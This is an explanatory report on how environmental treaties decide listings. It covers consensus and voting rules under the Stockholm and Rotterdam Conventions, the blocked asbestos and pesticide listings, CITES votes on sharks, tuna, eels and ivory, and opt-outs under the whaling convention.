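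The members settled the matter with two concessions. Supporters dropped the mention of marine plastic from the conclusion of the risk profile. The Chinese member proposed adding a reference to precaution, and several others accepted it while insisting that no uncertainty called for it. In September 2022 the committee recommended listing UV-328 in Annex A but allowing some uses to continue where no safe substitute was available, such as in spare parts for vehicles (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 26–30 September 2022*, 2022). The COP listed it in May 2023, three years after the Swiss proposal, and amended the entry in 2025 to exempt a use in aircraft.

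### How the conference decides, and who is bound

The COP may depart from the committee's advice, and it has added exemptions that the committee did not recommend, including some for chlorpyrifos in 2025. Parties must receive the text of a proposed listing at least six months before the meeting. If they cannot reach consensus, a three-quarters majority of the parties voting can adopt the listing. If 120 parties vote, adoption requires 90 votes, so 31 parties can block it.

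In May 2015, the parties could not reach consensus on listing pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, so they voted, and the listing passed. They added it to Annex A with an exemption for utility poles and their cross-arms, which the committee had recommended the year before. The same opposition would have blocked a listing under the Rotterdam Convention, which requires consensus.

An outvoted party can still opt out of the new duty within the year allowed, and it may withdraw its notice later. Canada is one of the countries bound only by changes they ratify, so it did not have to opt out of the endosulfan listing. The COP adopted that listing in 2011, and it took effect in Canada 11 years later (Government of Canada, 2022).

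A country that stays out of a chemical's listing counts as a non-party in trade in that chemical. While any exemption for the chemical is in effect, parties bound by the listing may sell it to such a country only if the buyer certifies each year what it will use the chemical for and promises to limit releases. Once no party has an exemption in effect, they may export an Annex A chemical only for disposal. Opting out is therefore easier for a country that makes the chemical for its own use than for one that has to import it.

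This flexibility does not extend to the criteria themselves. Parties can change Annexes D, E and F only by consensus, and a change binds every party from the date set in the decision, with no right to opt out. The voting rule is stricter than for the treaty's main text, which three quarters of those voting can amend, although such an amendment then needs ratification.

Changes to the criteria probably require consensus because the same criteria must apply to every party. If Canada is not bound by the endosulfan listing, the other parties can still apply it among themselves, but the committee cannot screen a chemical under different criteria for different parties. Without an opt-out, consensus is the only protection for a government that fears looser criteria. It also prevents a majority from making the criteria stricter to stop future listings.

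The criteria are very hard to update, and any party that disliked the Swiss argument about plastic could have blocked an amendment to Annex D. In 2021 the committee instead set up a working group to write guidance on how to apply the transport criterion. Such guidance does not require a vote of the parties. By October 2025 the committee had adopted documents on the subject that include plastic as a means of transport, as the Finnish member reminded colleagues during the debate on brominated dioxins. The committee now reads Annex D more broadly, although its wording has not changed and no party had to ratify anything.

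## What happens when a single party can block a listing?

Adding a chemical to Annex III, the Rotterdam Convention's main list, takes consensus, so one government can keep a chemical off the list for as long as it objects. A changing group of governments has kept chrysotile asbestos off it for about 20 years. The convention's listing criteria can be amended by three quarters of the parties voting, and a party that dislikes the change can opt out. The Stockholm Convention does the reverse, allowing votes on listings but requiring consensus to change the criteria.

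### What a listing requires

Companies may still make, sell and export a chemical listed in Annex III, but the listing gives importing countries a say beforehand, through a procedure called prior informed consent. The treaty text, the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (1998), sets out the steps. The secretariat sends each party a guidance document on the chemical, and the party has nine months to say whether it will accept imports, refuse them or accept them on conditions. Exporting countries then have six months to make their companies comply with the answer. If a country does not answer, exporters may not ship the chemical to it for one year unless the chemical is already registered or in use there, or the country's government expressly agrees.

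A country that refuses imports of a listed chemical must refuse them from every source and stop making the chemical for its own market, so it cannot use the procedure to shelter a local producer. Exporters must put hazard labels on listed chemicals. If people will handle the chemicals at work, exporters must also send each importer a safety data sheet.

National bans can lead to a review. Any party that bans or severely restricts a chemical to protect health or the environment must tell the secretariat within 90 days. Once the secretariat has a complete notification from each of two world regions, it passes them to the Chemical Review Committee, whose members are experts designated by governments. A developing country can also start a review alone, by reporting that a severely hazardous pesticide formulation is causing problems where its people use it. If the committee cannot reach consensus,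 it may recommend a listing by a two-thirds vote, but the conference must reach consensus to adopt the recommendation.

### Chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers mix into cement for roofing and pipes. The committee recommended listing it, and in 2006 the parties agreed that it met the criteria.

Canada, then an exporter, objected to the asbestos listing at the early meetings. It dropped its opposition in 2012, but other governments continued to block the listing. The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* lists seven countries accused of blocking it around 2013: Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Zimbabwe, India and Vietnam. The 2015 conference again failed to agree on the listing. Russia and Kazakhstan led the refusal in 2017, according to *Rotterdam Convention* (Ruff, 2017), an account from a Canadian campaign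 site.

By May 2025 Belarus and Laos had joined Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and India among the named objectors, while Ukraine and Vietnam were no longer named. Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. Thirty-three countries and the EU spoke in favour of listing, according to *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025), a daily report on the joint conferences of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions.

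Russia and Kyrgyzstan told that meeting that no evidence shows chrysotile is harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. These positions are very hard to defend, because the World Health Organization recognises chrysotile as a carcinogen (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 7 May 2025*, 2025). Its cancer agency has concluded that every form of asbestos causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The Australian Council of Trade Unions put deaths from asbestos-related disease at more than 200,000 a year, though that figure covers all types of asbestos.

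The industry's somewhat better argument is that chrysotile is safe if handled properly. A union alliance from the industry said its workers know how to handle it, and the Chrysotile Association said there was no evidence of harm from high-density chrysotile products. But if safety depends on handling, importers need to know about the hazard, and a listing would require labels and data sheets. Without a listing, the convention guarantees importers a warning only when the exporting country has banned or severely restricted the chemical at home, and the main countries selling chrysotile have not done so.

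Belarus, India, Kyrgyzstan and Laos also said that chrysotile matters to their economies, which is probably closer to the real reason. Solidar Suisse, a Swiss labour charity, and some unions said that the industry uses the failure to list chrysotile to argue that it can be used safely and to avoid health labelling. If they are right, each blocked listing also helps sales.

### The 2025 conference

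The 2025 conference considered ten candidates and listed two. The first was the pesticide carbosulfan, which the committee had recommended eight years earlier. No party opposed the listing, but CropLife, the pesticide industry's association, did.

The second was fenthion, in the concentrated form that African countries spray on quelea, small birds that eat grain crops. Chad had proposed listing it, and the proposal had been on the agenda for ten years. Sudan alone had blocked the listing at an earlier stage, according to RightOnCanada's *African countries launch action to end sabotage of UN Convention*. Delegates were unsure why the opposition had ended. Some wondered whether anyone still made the product, but an experienced observer said it was still made and used. The observer suggested that technical help, including a recent webinar on other ways to control the birds, might have ended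 the opposition.

The other eight went onto the agenda for 2027. The table combines the daily reports by Allan and colleagues with the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

| Candidate | What it is | Parties that objected in 2025 | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetochlor | Herbicide | Argentina, Guatemala, Paraguay, Venezuela; also Iran, Kenya and Malawi until there are alternatives | Private certifiers treat listed pesticides as banned |
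| Chlorpyrifos | Insecticide | Russia | Criteria not met |
| Chrysotile asbestos | Building material | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia | No proof of harm, or too little; economic importance |
| Iprodione | Fungicide | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Iran | Criteria not met; no affordable alternatives |
| Mercury | Metal | Argentina, Kyrgyzstan, Russia | Premature; criteria not met |
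| Methyl bromide | Fumigant | Iran, Russia; India had a reservation | Criteria not met |
| Paraquat | Herbicide | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay, Venezuela | Criteria not met |
| Paraquat dichloride formulations | Herbicide products | The same five and Guyana | Flawed risk evaluation; no alternatives |

No single bloc is responsible for all the blocked listings. Argentina, Ecuador, Paraguay and Iran all spoke in favour of listing chrysotile, then blocked the listing of pesticides. A government that objects to only one chemical can still block that listing, so with many candidates and 167 parties, most candidates are likely to conflict with at least one party's interests.

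The remedy depends partly on whether the objecting country uses the substance or produces it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the delays in listing carbosulfan and fenthion to countries that used them, and almost all the remaining obstruction to producers. An EU account published by the Austrian Parliament instead describes the parties blocking the pesticides as countries that use them in agriculture. The EU account seems to fit paraquat better, since several objectors spoke of farmers' livelihoods. Help with substitutes might eventually persuade those objectors, as it may have done with fenthion, but it's difficult to see what would persuade a country that mines asbestos.

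The Latin American objectors accept that a listing is not a ban, but they object to how other bodies use the list. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counts a pesticide in Annex III as highly hazardous, and governments have set a goal in a separate global framework to end the use of highly hazardous pesticides in farming by 2035. Argentina added that private certifiers refuse produce grown with listed chemicals, which shuts its farmers out of some markets.

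This argument has some merit, because a listing that feeds into a phase-out goal does more than share information. The point about certifiers is weaker. Observers told the conference that the major certification schemes had already marked the blocked chemicals as hazardous, so keeping them out of Annex III does not protect the farmers. Allan and colleagues recorded that supporters of a paraquat listing also said 72 countries had banned the herbicide with no proven effect on harvests, although that figure comes from campaign groups.

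Chlorpyrifos is the oddest case because the parties to the Stockholm Convention had agreed to eliminate it, with exemptions, days earlier in the same series of meetings. Under the Rotterdam Convention, the parties could not agree even to share information about trade in it. Other delegations pointed out that the Stockholm decision already made chlorpyrifos a highly hazardous pesticide, so a Rotterdam listing could not harm trade any further. Russia still said that the criteria were not met. It may have objected because a Rotterdam listing would have bound it automatically, whereas a new Stockholm listing binds it only if it ratifies the change.

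### Attempts to get around the veto

The consensus rule for Annex III is in the convention's main text, which three quarters of the parties voting can amend. So a large majority can, in principle, abolish the veto. Two groups of countries have tried to use this power.

In 2017, twelve African countries proposed letting a three-quarters majority add chemicals to Annex III. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) reported that the chrysotile industry was lobbying against the change. The EU said that it shared the African countries' frustration and that the "large majority of willing Parties" should at least be able to exchange information (Council of the EU, 2017). The conference set up a working group instead of adopting the amendment.

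The conference also left the voting clause in its rules of procedure in square brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 3 May 2017* (2017). That clause would allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance. Removing the brackets would not have allowed such a vote on listing chrysotile, because the clause applies "unless otherwise provided by the Convention", in the wording published by InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties. The convention does provide otherwise for Annex III.

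For the 2023 conference, Switzerland, Australia and Mali proposed a different design that would keep the veto over Annex III and add a new Annex VIII for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference had failed to list. Countries that ratified the amendment could add chemicals to Annex VIII by a three-quarters vote (Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, *Proposal to amend the Rotterdam Convention*, 2023) and apply the consent procedure among themselves. Twelve more countries joined as sponsors, and Mali withdrew.

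Nigeria called for a vote. Russia appealed twice against holding one and lost both times, but the parties had to decide each appeal by secret ballot, which took hours. The proposal then needed 99 votes to pass. It got 92 of 132, or 70%, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *UN Convention Defiled*.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) reported that a US observer had warned of "a troubling precedent" and asked for more effort to reach consensus. The proposal would have bound only the countries that ratified it, so the usual objection to majority voting, that it imposes duties on unwilling countries, did not apply. This was also the proposal's main weakness, because if Russia and Kazakhstan had not ratified it, their exporters, who sell much of the asbestos in question, would have had no new duties. Importers would have gained a guidance document and a formal way to refuse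 shipments from the countries that joined, which is useful but much less than an Annex III listing would provide.

In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed dropping any item that three ordinary meetings had failed to settle. A country could then have removed a candidate by objecting three times, at least until someone restarted the process with new data. Colombia, the EU and others replied that three failures should lead to a vote, and Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal. Brazil wanted a permanent committee on the convention's effectiveness, but the conference instead agreed to provide more training for committee members and to invite FAO and WHO experts to discuss how they use Annex III to define highly hazardous pesticides.

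### The case for consensus

Membership figures suggest that states will join a treaty in which they can be outvoted if they have some way to avoid the result. The Stockholm Convention allows votes and has 19 more parties than Rotterdam, but it also offers opt-outs and funding, so the comparison does not show that voting is harmless by itself. The figures still give little support to a reasonable worry about removing the veto, which is that exporters would leave. Defenders of the veto can argue that the consent procedure needs exporters inside the treaty, since a producer that loses a vote can leave on a year's notice, and importers then lose the information and cooperation they had.

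Rotterdam permits no reservations and does not let parties opt out of changes to Annex III, so the consensus requirement protects objecting parties instead, as it does for Stockholm's criteria. In practice, a listing places only a light duty on exporting countries, which mainly have to respect importing countries' decisions. But when an exporting country blocks a listing, importing countries that want it go without the labels, the guidance and the right to refuse shipments under the treaty.

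The convention still functions under this rule, and Annex III has grown from 27 chemicals to more than 50. But the chemicals added were those whose listing no party was willing to block, or which parties had stopped blocking.

### The same dispute in the plastics treaty talks

Governments have been negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution since 2022 but have never settled whether they may vote on it. The draft rules allowed a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. In Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, supported by Iran, India, Brazil and China, refused to continue until the others put that rule in brackets, which mark text as not yet agreed. Bryce recounts in *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* that the argument took two of the meeting's five days and ended with the rule in brackets. Talks in Busan in 2024 and Geneva in 2025 ended without a treaty, mainly because oil-producing states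 rejected limits on plastic production.

David Azoulay, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Bryce that the mere possibility of a vote makes countries negotiate in good faith, because nobody wants to lose one. Fernando Tormos-Aponte of the Just Transition Alliance, a coalition of environmental justice and labour groups, worried that outvoted countries would leave.

A vote on production limits would be harder to win than supporters of voting tend to suggest. About 100 countries want the limits, and 184 took part in the talks. If all of them voted, a two-thirds majority would require 123 votes. The 100 could win only if at least 34 of the others abstained or stayed away. A vote could perhaps have produced a weaker treaty, or a strong one without the big producers. But a new treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so the objection that voting forces duties on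 unwilling states is weaker here than for a Rotterdam listing.

Negotiators of the plastics treaty have voted on a chair but not on the treaty's substance. In February 2026, when they could not agree on a new chair, 155 members held a secret ballot under the draft rules and elected Julio Cordano of Chile, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Plastic treaty* reported. At informal talks in Nairobi in June, India again insisted that all decisions be made by consensus, according to *India Seeks Plastic Pollution Consensus, Safeguards Development Rights* (2026).

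Cordano has since written a guide for the negotiators that includes optional wording to leave production out of the treaty. Environmental groups criticized it in early December 2026 as a gift to the plastics industry, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and there is no sign that the countries have agreed on whether they can vote.

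## How does CITES vote on species that are worth money?

A single government cannot veto a CITES listing, although it can veto one under the Rotterdam Convention. To block a listing, a country that wants to keep trading a species needs enough allies to make up just over a third of the votes cast. Opponents of listing easily got enough votes for Atlantic bluefin tuna in 2010 and for eels in 2025. They also got enough for sharks in 2010, but have lost the main shark votes since. Shark fins are valuable too, so the price of a species cannot fully explain the results.

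### What a species has to meet

Appendix I covers species threatened with extinction and bans nearly all commercial trade in wild specimens. Appendix II covers species that could become threatened without trade controls. Companies may still sell these, but the exporting country must first find that the trade will not harm the species' survival. Listing a species in Appendix III does not require a vote.

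The tests for Appendices I and II are in CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*, which the parties adopted in 1994 and have amended several times. For Appendix I, a species must pass a trade test and at least one of three biological tests. The trade test is loose, because even potential demand from abroad is enough if it could endanger the species. A species passes a biological test if its wild population is small, its range is restricted or its numbers have declined markedly. The first two also require some further weakness, such as falling numbers.

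For some slow-breeding species, "small" means fewer than about 5,000 individuals. A marked decline means a fall to between 5% and 30% of the original population, or a loss of at least half within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. For commercially fished species, the 5% to 30% range is usually 5% to 20%, with the higher figures for species that reproduce slowly. A slow-breeding shark population that was once 100,000 tonnes would qualify for Appendix I at around 15,000 to 20,000 tonnes. It could qualify for Appendix II at up to about 30,000 tonnes, because a population 5 to 10 percentage points above the Appendix I range counts as near it.

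The resolution presents all these numbers as examples, and governments have argued over when they apply. Appendix II has two main tests. The first is whether a species would otherwise qualify for Appendix I in the near future, and the second is whether harvesting is pushing it towards a level that threatens its survival. In 2010 the CITES secretariat considered the definition of "decline" irrelevant to the second test, which does not use the word. On that reading, a fish could qualify even if its decline came nowhere near the percentages. Some parties and observers objected, and the 2013 text requires parties to read both tests together with the footnote on fish.

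Removing a species from the lists is harder than adding one. The parties must first move an Appendix I species to Appendix II and monitor the effect of trade for at least two intervals between conferences. They should allow even that move only with safeguards, such as an export quota or proof of good enforcement. When the evidence is uncertain, they are supposed to favour conservation and adopt measures proportionate to the risk.

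### Two rounds of voting

Committee I, which deals with biological matters, debates each proposal and makes a recommendation to the plenary, the full session that decides. CITES's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2022) require the chair to look for consensus and call a vote only if there is none. A listing put to a vote in either body needs two thirds of the yes and no votes.

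The plenary normally decides on the committee's recommendation without discussion, but a third of those voting can reopen the debate. A side that narrowly lost in committee therefore usually has enough votes to reopen it. Supporters may amend a proposal to narrow it or make it more precise, but never to widen it. Once the plenary has decided, the matter is closed until the next conference, two or three years later.

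The 2010 conference in Doha voted twice on the porbeagle, a shark that people catch for its meat. In committee, 86 parties voted for an Appendix II listing, exactly the number required, and 42 voted against. Two days later Singapore, citing confusion over the committee's voting, asked the plenary to reopen the matter. The plenary then voted 84 to 46 in favor, three votes short of the number required, and the listing failed.

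The table shows how contested proposals have fared since then. The 2010 and 2025 tallies come from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The 2013 figure comes from *The sharks fight back* (2013) by the French campaign group Robin des Bois, and the 2022 figures come from *CITES* (2022) in the Indian magazine Down To Earth. The percentages exclude abstentions, which the rules also leave out of the count.

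| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Bluefin tuna to Appendix I | 20 | 68 | 30 | 23% | Rejected |
| 2010 | Same, with a delay until May 2011 | 43 | 72 | 14 | 37% | Rejected |
| 2010 | Porbeagle to Appendix II (plenary) | 84 | 46 | 10 | 65% | Rejected |
| 2010 | Oceanic whitetip shark to Appendix II | 75 | 51 | 16 | 60% | Rejected |
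| 2013 | Porbeagle to Appendix II | 93 | 39 | 8 | 70% | Adopted |
| 2022 | Requiem sharks to Appendix II | 88 | 29 | 17 | 75% | Adopted |
| 2022 | Guitarfishes to Appendix II | 101 | 14 | 13 | 88% | Adopted |
| 2025 | Oceanic whitetip shark to Appendix I | 110 | 22 | 6 | 83% | Adopted |
| 2025 | All freshwater eels to Appendix II | 35 | 100 | 8 | 26% | Rejected |
| 2025 | Six sea cucumbers to Appendix II (plenary) | 59 | 72 | 8 | 45% | Rejected |
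| 2025 | Sale of Namibia's ivory stocks | 22 | 81 | 14 | 21% | Rejected |
| 2025 | Sale of Namibia's black rhino horn | 28 | 80 | 9 | 26% | Rejected |

In Doha, six proposals failed under the two-thirds rule despite having more votes for than against in their last ballot. Four would have listed sharks or corals, and the other two would have relaxed controls on bobcats and on Zambia's elephants, so the rule protected existing controls as well as existing trade. In Samarkand in 2025, none of the proposals finally rejected had a majority in its last recorded vote. Three proposals that had won a majority in committee but fallen short of two-thirds were narrowed and then passed by consensus in the plenary.

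### Bluefin tuna in 2010

Monaco proposed moving Atlantic bluefin tuna straight to Appendix I. Japan led the opposition. It consumed three quarters of the world catch, according to FishSec's *No tuna trade ban, probably* (2010). The fish was in steep decline, and even Canada, which opposed the listing, acknowledged this for the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Most members of an expert panel from the UN's FAO that reviewed the evidence supported Monaco, and all agreed that the tuna met the criteria for Appendix II.

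Opponents mainly argued that tuna should be left to the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which sets catch limits for it. Canada added that a ban on international trade would not affect domestic sales and that parties could avoid it by entering reservations. Japan objected that countries with small domestic markets would lose their income while richer ones kept selling at home. It also said that delisting was virtually impossible.

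The argument about home markets was fair, and WWF, a conservation group that supported the ban, even counted continued domestic sales as an advantage for traditional fishermen. The argument about ICCAT was weaker, because its members had traditionally set quotas above what their scientists recommended and had only recently stopped. Some delegates attributed that change to Monaco's proposal.

To answer Japan's last point, Norway suggested a clause that would end the listing after ten years unless the parties voted to keep it. The parties had not got far with this idea when Libya called for an immediate vote. Monaco's original proposal and a version with a delay added by the EU both lost heavily. Even with the delay, the proposal got 43 of the 115 votes cast and needed 77.

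### How sharks started to win

The opponents used many of the same arguments against listing sharks, but with less success. They wanted CITES to leave the matter to fisheries bodies, but, as New Zealand pointed out in Doha, those bodies had set no catch limits for hammerheads or porbeagles. The shark proposals came much closer to passing than the tuna proposal had.

In Bangkok in 2013 the committee approved Appendix II listings for five shark species: the porbeagle, the oceanic whitetip and three hammerheads. Japan, seconded by Gambia and India, asked the plenary to reopen the whitetip decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Sixteenth meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2013). This time the opponents did not get the one-third of votes needed to reopen the debate.

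In Panama in 2022, the parties listed the requiem sharks, a large family that supplies much of the fin trade. Dialogue Earth reported that Peru had wanted to leave out the blue shark. In Samarkand, all seven shark and ray proposals passed. Japan and China said that moving the whitetip to Appendix I had no scientific rationale, and their side got 22 votes. Indonesia and China tried to limit the proposal on manta and devil rays to two species, and lost 108 to 17.

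The oceanic whitetip shark's history suggests how long a lost vote can delay protection. The United States proposed an Appendix II listing in 2010, citing declines of 60% to 70% in parts of the Atlantic and up to tenfold in the central Pacific. If the Pacific figure was right, only about a tenth of that population remained, which is within the usual range for Appendix I. The species reached Appendix II in 2013 and Appendix I in 2025. The parties had most of their evidence at the start, so in this one case the delay came more from politics than from missing data.

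### Eels and sea cucumbers in 2025

The success of shark proposals did not extend to other seafood. The EU wanted to list every species of freshwater eel, arguing that young eels look so alike that inspectors cannot tell them apart. Opponents answered that several unlisted species were healthy, that rapid identification tests existed and that the listing would damage livelihoods. Japan asked for a secret ballot, and the proposal got barely a quarter of the votes. But the parties adopted a resolution on cooperating over eels.

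The EU also lost on six species of sea cucumber, by 76 votes to 50. Monaco had the debate reopened in plenary and offered a two-year delay before the listing took effect. That gained nine votes, when about 30 more were needed.

### Ivory and rhino horn

African elephants are on Appendix I, except for the populations of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe, which are on Appendix II under conditions that restrict the ivory trade. The original ban on the ivory trade dates from 1989. The parties allowed a single sale of stockpiled ivory in 2008, and governments still disagree about its effects.

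In 2010 Tanzania asked to sell its registered ivory and lost by 60 votes to 59. Zambia asked only for trade in hunting trophies, hides and live animals. Its request got 55 votes to 36, with 40 abstentions, but still failed. In 2025 Namibia's request to sell its ivory got only 22 votes. Tanzania's and Namibia's requests differed in their terms, but the fall from half the votes to about a fifth suggests that support for ivory sales has shrunk a lot.

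Namibia also failed with two proposals on rhinos, one of which would have capped annual trade in white rhino products at 200 kilograms, sold to verified partners. It argued that its herds had recovered and that trade could replace dwindling conservation funds. Kenya, Senegal and others replied that legal sales would revive demand and put weaker herds elsewhere at risk. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many parties had in mind the 2008 ivory sale, which some blame for increasing poaching and helping smuggled ivory pass as legal.

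The same conference allowed Kazakhstan to reopen trade in its saiga, an antelope whose numbers there had risen from 21,000 in 2003 to nearly four million. Kazakhstan had negotiated extra safeguards with the United States, the EU and Britain beforehand. Mongolia, whose saiga population is much more fragile, still objected.

After the Samarkand meeting, Japan's complaint about delisting looks about half right. The parties relaxed controls on the saiga, a fur seal, a South African antelope and a conifer, but refused to relax them on ivory, rhino horn and two African timber trees. They also refused for the peregrine falcon, although BirdLife International, a conservation group, said it was of least concern worldwide. A valuable species can probably leave the lists only after an overwhelming recovery, so an exporter has good reason to fight the first listing hard.

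### What seems to decide the result

Expert advice has some influence. In Doha, the FAO panel supported listing porbeagles and hammerheads, which got 67% and 63% of the vote in committee. It did not support listing corals or spiny dogfish, a small shark, and these got 52% and 47%. Most of the panel supported listing bluefin tuna, but it got 23%. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that advice sways undecided governments and has little effect when many countries earn money from a fishery. Australia's delegate said at the close that "economy rather than ecology dominated the debate".

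Range states, the countries where a species lives, have more influence when they agree with each other. Proposals for animals found in only one country, such as Ecuador's iguanas or Australia's geckos, usually pass without a vote. Range states' support helps less when a proposal would loosen controls. Several Central African governments asked to remove their own populations of two timber trees from Appendix II and failed to get even a simple majority. Range states' support also does not guarantee the listing they want. Tajikistan and its neighbours wanted the striped hyena on Appendix I, but other governments found the science insufficient, partly because some of it existed only in Russian. The hyena went onto Appendix II instead.

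Votes are closest when range states disagree. Pakistan supported listing guggul, a shrub that people tap for its resin, while India and Oman opposed it. The proposal lost in committee, came back with an exemption for finished retail products and passed by 79 votes to 39, the minimum it needed.

Sponsorship may explain the shark votes better than any of this. In 2010 the United States and the EU introduced the shark proposals, with the Pacific island state of Palau as co-sponsor. In 2025 Panama, Brazil, Ecuador, the Maldives, Benin and Senegal introduced six of the seven shark proposals, and Zimbabwe spoke for the whole African region in support of the whitetip. Small island states described the economic and cultural value of sharks to them. The failed proposals on eels and sea cucumbers came from the EU. Japan cannot easily argue that a listing favours rich countries when poorer ones are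 asking for it. But Britain's proposal on gulper sharks passed easily, as did an EU proposal on another sea cucumber.

Lobbying is the hardest factor to measure. FishSec, which campaigns for sustainable fisheries, said that Japan had lobbied hard among smaller developing countries with tuna fisheries before the Doha vote. The Japanese embassy there served bluefin sushi at a party for delegates, according to DW's *Rare fish lose out at Doha meet on endangered species* (2010). Activists also alleged bribery and threats. Nobody can check such allegations against the votes when the ballot is secret.

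### Secret ballots

Any party can ask for a secret ballot, which is held if ten others second the request. Until 1985 one party's request was enough, and from 1987 to 1992 a majority had to agree. In early 1994 Zimbabwe suggested requiring only five seconders, according to SSN, a network of conservation groups. The parties settled on ten later that year.

Under CITES's rules, the conference should not normally use secret ballots. The EU's member states complained in CITES's *Proposal to improve transparency of voting during meetings* (2013) that it had held 69 between 1994 and 2010, many on marine species, elephants and ivory. They wanted each request for a secret ballot to need majority approval in an open vote. Their best argument was that if nobody knows how a government voted, nobody can ask it whether it applied the criteria. They also pointed out that CITES had grown from 120 parties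 to 175, which made it much easier to find the ten seconders each request needed.

A secret ballot can protect a small country from being punished for its vote by a larger one it depends on for aid or trade. Secrecy may also make votes harder to buy, since the buyer cannot check how a country voted. But it also hides the vote from the country's own citizens, who have a better claim to know. Rules vary among other treaties. The Stockholm Convention allows a secret ballot whenever one party asks, while the whaling commission allows them only for elections and for choosing meeting places.

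The EU's proposal led to one of the angriest sessions in the treaty's history. Delegates could not agree whether changing the rule required a simple majority or two thirds, and Iceland asked for the vote on the secret-ballot rule to be held by secret ballot. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *16th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CoP16)* (2013) reported shouting and banging of placards. The ten-seconder rule was still in the 2022 text.

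Requests for secret ballots have often come from governments that want trade to continue. Tunisia asked for one on corals, Japan on eels, and Iceland on bluefin tuna, according to Oceana's *CITES Fails to Protect Atlantic Bluefin Tuna* (2010). Recent results give little sign that secrecy helps these governments. In Samarkand, four shark and ray proposals each got more than 80% in secret ballots. The sea cucumber proposal did slightly better in its secret plenary vote than in committee, though the added delay could explain that. Secrecy could still decide a close vote like the one on the porbeagle, where three governments made the difference.

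### Does a listing help the species?

Critics of listing argue that a ban leaves demand in place and hands the trade to smugglers. Supporters answer that smugglers do better when they can pass their goods off as legal. A customs officer, for example, cannot easily tell a legal tusk from a poached one once both are carved. Whether legal supply replaces illegal supply or disguises it probably depends on the product.

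The smuggling argument is much weaker for Appendix II, which leaves commercial trade open. The burden there is administrative. In 2010 Cambodia objected that developing countries lack the resources to assess whether their porbeagle exports are sustainable. In return, governments learn what is being traded. Before the parties listed giraffes, only the United States had data on trade in them. IFAW, a campaign group that was arguing to keep the listing, counts more than 1,500 trade records since then, from 37 exporting countries. Records alone do not protect giraffes, but without them nobody could tell whether the trade was a threat.

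Recoveries are poor evidence for or against strict trade controls, because countries that support them often fight poaching at home too, and the saiga recovered under both. Kazakhstan's decision to sell again should be more informative, particularly if poaching rises in Mongolia, where the saiga is still scarce. The parties next meet in Panama in 2028.

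## What can a party do when it is outvoted?

Japan has repeatedly been outvoted on sharks at CITES since 2013, but many of the resulting listings do not bind it because it entered reservations in time. Treaties on wildlife and fisheries commonly let outvoted governments opt out in this way. The deadline is usually 60 to 90 days, though the Stockholm Convention allows a year, and most of these treaties require only a letter, without reasons. The effect of opting out varies much more than the procedure. A government that opts out of a catch limit can keep fishing, but it still has to find a buyer if it opts out of a trade ban.

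### How one objection leads to others

If a government objects to a change in the whaling Schedule within the first 90 days, the other governments get another 90 days to object. If an objection arrives late in this second period, they have 30 days from its receipt. For example, if Norway objects on day 85 and Japan on day 175, the other governments have until day 205. The 30-day extension happens only once, so the period for objections cannot exceed about 210 days.

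The drafters did this because a government may be willing to accept a limit on whaling only if its competitors do, since a fleet that stops while its rivals carry on leaves them more whales. The government therefore needs to know who has objected before it commits itself.

Objections can also remove most of a measure's effect. In the early 1980s the International Whaling Commission banned commercial whalers from killing minke whales with the cold grenade harpoon, which carries no explosive. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union all objected, according to the footnotes in its *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018). These were most of the countries that hunted minke whales, so at first the ban mainly bound countries that did not hunt them.

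### The moratorium and the three countries that kept whaling

In July 1982 the commission adopted the moratorium on commercial whaling, voting 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The required three-quarters majority was 24 votes. The commission promised to review the moratorium by 1990 and consider other limits, but it has not set any above zero since.

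Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union, four of the seven governments that voted no, objected. Brazil, South Korea and Iceland accepted the result. Iceland's parliament had decided by a single vote not to object. Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983. The United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of its fishing grounds, and Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988. Norway and Russia have kept their objections, although Russia no longer hunts whales commercially.

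Japan continued whaling for three decades under a rule in the convention that lets any government issue its own permits, without a vote, to kill whales for research. It sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research, and Japan then started a new one.

The table adds up annual figures from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*, which run to 2022 and include whales that crews killed but lost.

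| Country | Legal basis | Period | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Objection | 1986–87 and 1993–2022 | 16,127 |
| Soviet Union | Objection | 1985/86 and 1986/87 seasons | 6,056 |
| Japan | Objection | 1985/86 season to 1987 | 5,519 |
| Japan | Its own research permits | 1987/88 season to 2019 | 17,637 |
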